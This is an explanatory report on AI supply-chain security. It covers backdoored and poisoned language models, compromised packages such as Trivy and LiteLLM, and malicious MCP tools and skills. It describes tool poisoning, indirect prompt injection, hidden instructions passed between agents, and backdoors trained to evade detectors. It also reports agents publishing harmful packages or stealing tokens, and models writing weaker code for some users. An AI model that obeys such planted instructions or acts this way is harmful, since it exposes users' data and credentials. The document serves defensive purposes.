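Microsoft's scanner is the most useful of these for an organisation that downloads models, but its results have limits. The team planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself, in models of at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The approach works less well if the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the free-writing step on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512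 outputs was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

False alarms matter more when a detector runs on every request. If the hypothetical insurer received 5,000 requests a day and used LoRAScan, it would wrongly reject about 170 of them.

An attacker who knows about a detector can also train a model to evade it. When Khilar did this, the detector found none of the triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also reviews mathematical proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those proofs don't cover attackers who can only poison training data, so detection may remain more useful against poisoned data than against a malicious model maker. A clean scan lowers the chance that a model contains a known type of backdoor, but it can't prove that the model is free of backdoors.

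### Where suppliers' data can go wrong

Web collections are the most exposed because anyone can add to them. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers bought expired addresses and gained control of what later users would download. They also warn that poisoned text may make up a larger share of the data in languages with less text online. An insurer in Johannesburg might therefore face more risk when it uses AI to serve customers in Zulu than in English.

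A bought dataset is smaller and easier to check, but poisoned examples may look harmless. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes an attack in which the poisoned examples contain only the word "Sure" and no harmful text, so a filter that searches for dangerous content would pass them all. After fine-tuning, a trigger in the prompt makes the model comply with harmful requests.

Labelling contractors write or grade the examples used in fine-tuning, so they can poison the data without a technical attack. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, although researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of web poisoning. Having two people at different firms label some of the same examples makes it harder for one person to plant a pattern unnoticed.

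Document search feeds cause problems soonest, because a new document can affect answers within minutes of arriving. The insurer's feed might mix its own policy documents with a supplier's repair prices and letters from claimants. The assistant should treat all outside text as information and never as instructions, but models don't reliably distinguish the two.

### Controls on data and on what the model can do

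Quarantine means holding new data in separate storage until someone has checked it. The delay gives other customers time to report a problem and lets the organisation compare each delivery with the last. Graf and colleagues suggest a similar check for web data, treating comments that appear between two visits to a page as higher risk. Quarantine suits training data, which is rarely urgent, better than a feed of current prices. It also does little against poison in the first delivery.

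Source records should show where each item of training data came from, when it arrived, who labelled it and which models were trained on it. They don't show that the data is sound, but if an organisation discovers that a contractor's work is poisoned, it can use them to remove that work and find every model trained on it.

Sampling works if there are enough poisoned examples to find. If 250 examples in a set of 100,000 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 92% chance of reading at least one of them. If only ten are poisoned, the number that Paxton-Fear needed, the chance is about 10%. The reviewer also has to recognise the poison, which would be difficult with examples like those in *The 'Sure' Trap*.

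A comparison model can reveal changes that a person would miss. An organisation can train one version with the new data and one without, or send the same inputs to another developer's model, then investigate where the answers differ. This method works well for detecting broad shifts, such as a sudden preference for one repair firm. It can't detect a backdoor if the inputs don't contain the trigger, or if both models learned the backdoor from the same poisoned web data.

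Limiting what a model's output can trigger is the best protection against backdoors that nobody has found. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with least privilege in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. An agent that can't download and run scripts is immune to the attack they built. The same limits reduce the harm from poisoned documents at run time. However, if the insurer's assistant is allowed to recommend settlements, these limits won't stop a backdoor that makes certain claims look more deserving. A person reviewing the settlement might notice, but only by checking the claim independently.

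### Does the model's country of origin matter?

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some US politicians regard that as a security risk in itself. In a joint congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and the government later paid billions of dollars to remove. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

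1. A developer can shape a model's behaviour in ways that users can't see.
2. The Chinese state has the power to make Chinese developers serve its interests.
3. Chinese models already behave in ways that harm foreign users.
4. Ordinary evaluations may not detect this behaviour.
5. Organisations should therefore treat Chinese origin as a security risk in its own right.

The first and fourth premises are well supported, but they apply to every developer. The second is about law and politics more than technology. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Chinese law requires models and their training data to reflect "Core Socialist Values". That establishes state influence over content, but falls short of evidence that the state has ordered a backdoor. A buyer in Frankfurt or São Paulo might also ask a similar question about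 American suppliers.

The third premise accounts for most of the dispute that testing can settle, and the results are mixed. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American models. The evaluation was hardly neutral, since it described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. CAISI's later work is less one-sided. It found GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

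Any attacker can exploit a model that is easy to hijack, but this weakness doesn't imply that the developer planted anything. Tests of the code that models write address that concern more directly. Help Net Security reports that the US contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. The largest increase was about 130%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models. Booz Allen said that its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

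*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a smaller effect for Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt identified the customer as a US defence contractor. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that buyers should test a coding model with their own identity in the prompt.

Running an open-weight model on its own machines keeps an organisation's data, and its copy of the model, out of the developer's reach. The comparison with Huawei is weaker here, since a downloaded model doesn't need its maker's continuing support as a telephone network does. But local hosting doesn't remove any censorship, tendency to write insecure code, vulnerability to hijacking or backdoor already in the weights. Booz Allen's trials included locally hosted copies as well as cloud services.

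A rule based only on a model's origin would also miss tampering later in the supply chain. Anyone can download an American model, alter it as Paxton-Fear did and publish the result under a convincing name. Buyers need to know who made their copy as well as who trained the original.

The evidence supports treating a model's origin as one factor among several and weighting it according to how the model is used. Origin matters most where a foreign state has a strong motive and a single bad output could do serious damage, as with code for a defence contractor, because no available test can rule out a backdoor. It matters much less for the insurer's search model, which ranks documents but cannot act on them. Even so, the insurer might have to avoid a Chinese model if it wanted US government work, because some agencies have barred such models from government systems that contractors use.

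## Compromised software packages and build tools

In a package compromise, an attacker publishes malicious code under the name of a genuine software package, usually with a password or key stolen from its maintainers. People who already use the package then receive the malicious version as an ordinary update. A compromised build tool can steal the publishing keys held in build pipelines, which attackers can then use to compromise more packages.

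Three other problems look similar but need different responses:

| Problem | What happens | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Package compromise | An attacker adds malicious code to a genuine package | Remove the bad version and replace every key it could reach |
| Vulnerable but honest package | The maintainers make a mistake that an attacker could exploit | Install the corrected version |
| Look-alike name | An attacker registers a name close to that of a popular package | Check the spelling and publisher before the first installation |
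| Invented name | A coding model recommends a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker registers the name | Check that the package has a history and a known maintainer |

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, many with look-alike names, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Careful spelling doesn't protect against package names invented by an AI model, because the developer types exactly what the model suggested. A list of approved packages works better. SC Media (2026) reports that in 2026 an AI agent under evaluation published a harmful package to PyPI after reading setup instructions that named a nonexistent dependency.

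### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security flaws, and many build pipelines run it automatically. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack on Trivy to late February 2026, when someone exploited a mistake in the settings of its build pipeline and stole a powerful access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this first theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later use of the access to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

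Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its keys, but it missed some. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the replacement took a few days and the company didn't cancel all the old keys at once, so an attacker with one working key could have used it to copy the new ones.

On 19 March TeamPCP used the remaining access to change Trivy's release tags. A tag is a readable label, such as a version number, that points to one saved state of the source code, called a commit. Anyone with enough access can move a tag to a different commit. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service, and all seven on a companion component that installs it. Pipelines that used these tags then fetched malicious code, even though the version numbers had not changed. The attackers copied the author names, dates and messages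 of the original commits, so the history looked normal at a glance. They also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

The malicious component stole secrets before running the genuine scan, so users saw the result they expected. On GitHub's own build machines, it searched the memory of the program running the job, where GitHub keeps the job's secrets. It sent what it found to a web address containing a misspelling of Aqua Security's name.

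LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why this exposed the project's publishing keys: the pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, all its stages shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived keys. Trivy could therefore read the key to LiteLLM's PyPI account, although it only needed to read code.

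The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that both versions contained the same credential-stealing program, with different triggers. In 1.82.7, it ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so starting any Python program in that environment ran the malware, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

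According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), the project's source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout. A customer who reviewed only that code would therefore have found nothing. The first accounts differed on how the bad versions reached PyPI. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, wrote that the poisoned build had published them, while LiteLLM reported a direct upload that bypassed its pipeline. The Hacker News (2026) cites a Python Packaging Authority advisory that connects the two accounts: the attackers took a PyPI token through Trivy and then used it to upload the files. CloudSEK now also regards the accounts as describing stages of one attack.

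A plug-in in the code editor of an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company, fetched a compromised version of LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, according to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Nobody there had decided to update LiteLLM. A bug revealed the malware, because each Python process the malware started set it off again, until about 11,000 processes froze the engineer's laptop.

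### How long the bad versions were available

Published figures for the length of the LiteLLM exposure range from about 40 minutes to about two and a half hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes, ending at 11:25, with 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

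PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. The log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows that the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 and found the malicious file inside, so the quarantine can't have begun at 11:25. PyPI also puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the minute the engineer emailed PyPI's security team. The quarantine would then have started at about 13:11.

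The two download counts are consistent, because the smaller one covers only the first 46 minutes. Neither equals the number of victims, because one company's build pipeline may download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never loaded the gateway module.

LiteLLM advises treating any installation between 10:39 and 16:00 as suspect. This window is safer for searching records than the 40-minute figure, which would wrongly clear a build that ran at 12:30. Organisations should also search their stored copies of packages, since new machines could install a bad version from an internal cache days later.

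### Why an AI gateway is a valuable target

Someone who steals the keys in an AI gateway can run up bills on the owner's accounts with every model supplier, and may also read data stored in those accounts. The hypothetical insurer would lose control of all its hosted-model accounts in a single theft. Gateways also tend to run close to databases and cloud accounts, and the LiteLLM malware collected keys to those too.

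The compromise had a larger effect because LiteLLM is so widely used. PyPI estimates 15 to 20 million installations a week, and FutureSearch found 2,337 other PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM directly. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

Trend Micro concludes that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through the developer tools LiteLLM used. That is probably right, and the stolen files are consistent with it. In SOCRadar's analysis of records from 2,188 organisations, 321 had exposed Amazon cloud keys and 157 had exposed OpenAI keys.

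### The European Commission breach

The European Commission, the best-documented victim, lost its key five days before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, assesses with high confidence that attackers entered the Commission's cloud through Trivy. The Commission had received the malicious version of Trivy through its normal update channels.

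On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to an Amazon cloud account that supports the Commission's public websites. They searched for more keys the same day. They also used the stolen key to create a second key under an existing user. The second key could have kept working if the Commission had cancelled only the first.

The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, and the Commission disabled the keys the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB uncompressed, including names, email addresses and some email content. The extortion group ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March.

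The data relates to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service (42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies). No websites went offline, but clients could have lost data even if they had never used Trivy themselves. The stolen key also gave management rights over other Commission accounts, although CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them.

### What the exposure counts mean

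In August 2026 several security companies published counts of the organisations they had identified in the files TeamPCP stole. CloudSEK listed more than 2,500. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock, another security company, found 2,488 corporate domains, and SOCRadar analysed 2,188 records. The similar totals don't confirm one another, because CloudSEK and Hudson Rock both describe a collection of about 434,000 files. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* describes these as 434,000 build pipelines, but one pipeline can produce many files.

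An organisation counts as exposed if a file in the collection appears to come from its build machines. Proving a breach would also require evidence that an attacker got into its systems, for example by using a key from the file. CloudSEK's "high confidence" label refers only to whose machine produced the file, as The Hacker News explains. Volkswagen has that label in SOCRadar's list, with 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets. Investigators can also name the wrong organisation. Hudson Rock describes a file that contained a SiriusXM email address but came from the systems of a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

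The counts also miss some organisations. Hudson Rock could attribute 118,829 captures from build machines to an owner, about 27% of the collection if each capture is one file. Many of the others contain passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so a company may still be affected even if it isn't on a list.

The name "LiteLLM breach" may have led some companies to search for the wrong package. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) already had files in the collection before 24 March, which suggests Trivy was the source. Among national web domains, Germany had the most exposed organisations (96), followed by Brazil (72) and France (40). Counting by national domain leaves out companies with .com addresses, so it gives little indication of exposure in the United States.

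The evidence of actual harm is better for a smaller group. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, knew of more than 1,000 affected online software environments by early April. Exposed organisations may also be breached much later. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen keys long after the original attack, and TechRadar reported that some keys still worked nearly five months after it.

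### Shai-Hulud and the limits of a sandbox

A package worm steals a developer's publishing token, adds itself to the packages the developer maintains, and publishes the infected versions. Anyone who installs one may then spread the worm. Shai-Hulud is a family of such worms that has repeatedly hit npm. SC Media reports that a version called Mini Shai-Hulud and a second worm, Miasma, spread in May and June 2026. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages, and the next reached 32 packages for Red Hat's cloud services.

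In October attackers targeted Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents and the code they write in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious version of the package that developers install to use the platform. The malware ran during installation, on the developer's computer or build server. Tensorlake's sandbox had no flaw, but it gave no protection because the malware ran outside it. An organisation that buys a sandbox for its agents still has to protect the machine where it installs the sandbox's software.

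Researchers caught the release about 11 minutes after publication. At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded about 13 times by then.

### Fixing versions by hash

An organisation can fix a version by recording the hash of the exact file or commit it has approved and having its tools reject anything else. A pipeline that fixed Trivy's component to a full commit hash would have kept fetching the genuine code on 19 March, because the attackers could move a tag but couldn't make their altered commit match the old hash. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* warns against treating movable tags as a security boundary. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered Trivy tags, so the badge is no substitute for the hash.

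A Python lock file lists every package an application needs, including indirect ones, with its hash. PyPI warns that the common `pip freeze` command records only names and versions. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway) because its build used fixed versions.

FutureSearch notes that a lock file doesn't protect customers who install the organisation's own library, because their installers choose versions afresh. A pinned component can also download an unpinned one while it runs. A pinned version keeps its known flaws until someone updates it, so every organisation eventually has to decide when to trust a new release.

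### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any release younger than a chosen age, such as the three days in PyPI's example. The table shows whether a three-day wait would have protected against several 2026 attacks, including one on Telnyx, a telephony package that TeamPCP compromised three days after compromising LiteLLM.

| Attack | How long it lasted | Would three days have been enough? |
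|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours 20 minutes | Yes |
| Altered Trivy tags | Up to about 12 hours | Not reliably |
| Tensorlake | About 11 minutes to detection | Yes |

Even a one-day wait would have blocked the four new releases. It would also have blocked a separate malicious LiteLLM release in October, which PyPI quarantined in under two hours, according to GitGuardian (2026). But the altered Trivy tags carried old version numbers and forged dates, so a tool that judged age by either would have let them through. A waiting period therefore has to be combined with fixed hashes.

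The good results partly reflect which attacks people know about, since a malicious release that nobody notices for a month would pass a three-day wait. Those who wait also free-ride on people who install releases sooner. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed the laptop of someone who had installed it within minutes of release. If everyone had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later. Still, security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI without depending on them for their work. Universal waiting would probably delay some discoveries, but one company's decision to wait makes almost no difference.

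Urgent security fixes are a stronger reason for exceptions. LiteLLM later fixed an unintentional flaw that could let outsiders use protected management functions without logging in. If the insurer's gateway had this flaw, a three-day wait would give attackers three more days to read about it and look for gateways that still had it. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

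Exceptions to the waiting period should require a published security advisory, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The LiteLLM flaw affected only installations that met three conditions, so the insurer should first check whether its own installation meets them. If so, the insurer can compare the new code with the old, install that version by hash, and keep the waiting period for everything else. Otherwise, the update can wait as usual.

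### Limiting what a build tool can steal

Short-lived credentials would have helped LiteLLM. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives a pipeline a token that soon expires, whereas LiteLLM's old token worked until someone cancelled it. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted the system after the attacks. FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March compromise. The system probably would have stopped the direct upload, but malware running in the publishing stage could still use a new token before it expired.

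Separate build machines reduce that risk. LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline so that tests, security scans and publishing run in isolated environments, so a malicious scanner can no longer access the publishing credentials. Aqua Security reports that its paid product escaped compromise because the company builds it separately and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

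Credentials should also carry only the permissions they need. The Commission's stolen key had management rights over several accounts, and CERT-EU recommends least privilege for pipeline keys. Even with limited permissions, though, a key that updates the insurer's claims assistant must still be able to change it.

Limits on outbound traffic can stop malware from sending out stolen keys. A build machine needs to contact only a few addresses, such as its package registry and code host, so a list of approved addresses would have blocked the misspelled one that the Trivy malware used. But if that transfer failed and the malware found a suitable GitHub token, it fell back to creating a public repository in the victim's account and uploading the encrypted data there. Most companies can't block GitHub without stopping their builds. Narrow credentials offer some protection, because the fallback in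 Trivy's build component needed a token with a user's wider permissions, and the default token that GitHub gives each job wouldn't have worked.

These controls take time and sometimes disrupt work. The Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* describes how the foundation disabled all build components it had previously allowed because they came from "verified creators". The foundation accepted that some of its projects' builds might fail while it investigated.

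### Replacing keys after an exposure

Datadog Security Labs recommends treating any machine that installed a bad LiteLLM version as having exposed every credential it could reach. Uninstalling the package does nothing about copied keys, and neither does deleting a key from a file. Only the service that issued a key can make it stop working. A sensible order of work is:

1. Disconnect the affected machines and remove any malicious program set to run again.
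2. From a clean machine, cancel all the exposed keys together and issue new ones.
3. Search for keys, users and repositories that the attackers created while they had access.
4. Check any software that the affected pipeline published.

Aqua Security's experience in March is why the keys are cancelled together, and the second key in the Commission's account is why the search is needed.

Cleaning infected machines comes before cancelling keys because the Tensorlake malware monitored stolen GitHub tokens and, under some conditions, could wipe the user's home directory when someone cancelled one. However, a thief can keep using the keys during cleaning. If cleaning would take more than an hour or two, it is probably better to switch the machines off, cancel the keys at once and rebuild from trusted copies. Switching the machines off destroys evidence held in memory, but it also stops the malware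 from wiping files.

Cancelling many keys at once will also interrupt the services that use them. The insurer could cut off its claims assistant in all seven cities if it didn't know which keys the gateway needed. It should list each key's owner and purpose beforehand, and practise replacing the keys on a quiet day.

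## Tools and extensions loaded by AI agents

An agent extension is anything an organisation adds to an AI agent to give it new abilities or instructions. The common kinds are:

- MCP servers: programs that offer tools or data to an agent, for example to send email or search a database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024.
- Skills: written instructions for a particular job, often with scripts, that the agent reads when the job comes up.
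- Plug-ins: additions to the program an agent runs in, such as a code editor.
- Configuration files: settings that name the servers an agent should start, sometimes with standing instructions.

Many extensions arrive through npm or PyPI, so their code carries the same risks as any other package. Their text can also be a risk. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The agent's software passes this list to the model, which uses it to decide what to call. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the model can't distinguish a description from its operator's instructions. In an attack that security specialists call tool poisoning, a calculator with harmless code could have a description that tells the agent to read a password file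 before every sum.

Extensions also act with the agent's permissions, so malicious text only has to get the agent to use the access it already has, whereas malware in an ordinary package has to find keys and send them out. OX Security, which sells software security tools, studied 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and none ran code at installation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Skills are also harder to monitor than MCP tools, because an organisation can log every call to an MCP tool but a skill's effect depends on the conversation around it, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*.

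### A malicious email server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through it. The package impersonated Postmark, which had not published an MCP server on npm. The security company Koi, which found the attack, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email, including any password resets and invoices, to the package's author.

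According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the author uploaded the postmark-mcp package on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months before turning malicious, which doesn't fit these dates. A rule against packages less than a month old would have excluded the package, but a three-day wait for new releases probably wouldn't have, because the public record of the malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the malicious release.

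Koi guessed that 300 organisations were sending the package's author 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643, including an unknown number of clean versions or repeat downloads. The attack did take email, but nobody has established how much.

### Malicious skills in public stores

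ClawHub is a store of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. The Hacker News (February 2026) reported that Koi had audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones (12%). Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposedly necessary program that actually stole passwords from Macs.

Wider surveys found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 (0.16%), and *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among about 150,000 from seven stores (0.27%). The gap probably reflects how few attackers were involved. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traced most of the 703 malicious skills it examined from ClawHub to a few large campaigns, so a store's rate depends heavily on whether one of those groups was active at the time of the survey. These figures don't show how many people installed the skills.

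Stores' own checks miss some attacks. ClawHub added two scanners after the February reports, yet Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills still available between February and May. One had 22 MB of padding after its malicious instructions, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 harmful skills in three stores that claim to run security checks. MCP marketplaces have a similar problem. OX Security submitted a harmless test server to 11 of them and nine accepted it, according to Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). Buyers therefore shouldn't assume that a listed tool has been vetted.

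Uninstalling a malicious skill may not end the attack. One skill in *MalSkillBench* added itself to the agent's start-up settings, so every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code even if the user never used the skill again. Clean-up therefore has to include the agent's configuration files.

### Honest extensions with flaws

The program nginx-ui is a web interface for managing nginx, which runs many websites. Its developers added an MCP server so that agents could change a site's settings, but one of the server's two addresses didn't check for a login. Pluto Security found that this flaw, CVE-2026-33032, gave anyone on the same network access to 12 tools, seven of which could alter or restart the web server. An attacker could have redirected all of a site's traffic. The developers released a fix on 15 March 2026, and attackers exploited the flaw that month. Pluto Security counted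 about 2,600 installations exposed to the internet, but didn't establish how many were vulnerable or name any victims.

Flaws can also occur in software on the user's machine, such as mcp-remote, which connects an agent to remote servers. During login, the server supplies the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opened that address without checking it properly. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) shows that a malicious server could use this to run commands on the machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scores 9.6 out of 10 for severity and affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Version 0.1.16 fixes it. JFrog demonstrated the attack only in tests. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), includes a US government entry that lists exploitation as "none", but the entry dates from the day of disclosure, so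 it doesn't cover later attacks.

If a supplier runs the server, customers can't install a fix themselves. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana discovered a bug in its MCP server that could show one customer's projects, comments and files to another. No outsider had attacked the server. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) says that Asana switched the MCP feature off from 5 to 17 June.

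Some MCP servers have been abandoned, so their flaws will never be fixed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs into coding agents that install these servers. Glow Labs studied only sessions with an abandoned server, and in 98% of them the agent appears to have recalled the old name from its training data. The figure doesn't show how often agents install abandoned servers. Npm users have downloaded these packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, and four serious flaws in them remain open. Glow Labs had seen no attacks on the flaws.

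To start a server on the user's machine, MCP runs whatever command the configuration file contains, even if that command doesn't start a server. OX Security calls this a flaw in the protocol. Anthropic replied that the user can refuse any change to the file, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. That safeguard depends on the agent's software, and Xakep reports that prompt injection could change the settings in one code editor, Windsurf, without a click from the user. Either way, an organisation should review configuration files from outsiders as carefully as it reviews their programs.

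### Descriptions that change after approval

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can send a harmless tool description when the user approves the tool and a malicious one the next day. MCP lets the server notify the agent's software of the change but doesn't require the software to ask for consent again. *MCP-38* (2026) found that current software doesn't alert users either.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host. Most of those moves were probably routine, but users can't tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so users can't see changes to them there.

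Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for openly malicious tool descriptions and found none. OX Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged. The results are compatible because OX Security's figure covers only servers that already looked suspicious, and Kraishan's scanner couldn't recognise disguised wording.

In a closely related attack, a skill called money-radar offered financial advice. Unit 42 found that it fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website every time it ran, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended, and earn commission on it, without changing the skill that users had installed.

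### Untrusted content from an honest tool

An agent may also receive malicious instructions through a tool that works correctly. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers sent a crafted Slack message to an agent through an approved Slack server (CVE-2025-54135). This is indirect prompt injection, which poisoned documents can also cause.

The instructions can then spread between agents. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, demonstrated attacks in which one agent passed hidden instructions to another, disguised as an ordinary task. The second agent trusted the request because it came from a colleague's system, but might have refused it from an outsider. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that the affected systems had links to Google, JPMorgan Chase, and the French and US governments. Google and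 the security company Rapid7 fixed flaws in their tools. The report describes no stolen data.

### What the May 2026 guidance asks

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access.

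The agencies recommend an approved list of outside tools and versions, rechecked regularly, and readable logs of tool use. They also recommend plain tool descriptions, because AI agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The advice is mainly for developers and vendors, but the agencies suggest that buyers use it when choosing products.

Organisations that run agents should give them little autonomy at first and check permissions at every request, since an approval given when the agent starts can become outdated. They should use short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. A person should approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm, and the organisation, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

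The guidance isn't binding, but read literally, it would rule out the hypothetical insurer's claims assistant, because medical reports are sensitive. However, it also sets out approval rules for high-stakes actions, so the agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

### Testing the controls on an email tool

Suppose the insurer's assistant can read claim files and has two tools, a web reader and an email tool that can only send. Suppose also that staff handle claimants' letters. With only the email tool, the assistant would read nothing from outsiders, so no outsider could tell it what to send.

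The insurer then adds the web reader to look up repair prices. A garage's website contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to email the claimant's medical report to a stranger. Both tools work as designed, but the assistant now has access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists this as a known type of attack, in which legitimate tools cause harm in combination.

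The table compares how the main controls would handle this attack and a malicious email tool like postmark-mcp.

| Control | Malicious email tool | Honest email tool beside a web reader |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Works if the reviewer confirms the publisher with Postmark | No effect, because both tools are on the list |
| Fixed version | Works only if the insurer fixed a version before 1.0.16 | No effect, because neither tool changes |
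| New review when a description changes | No effect, because only the code changed | No effect |
| Separate credentials for each tool | Limits the loss to email | Little effect, because the assistant carries data between the tools |
| Human approval of each email | Fails if the tool adds the hidden copy after approval | Works if the person checks the recipient and contents |
| Limits on combining tools | Little effect, because the email tool is itself the thief | Works |

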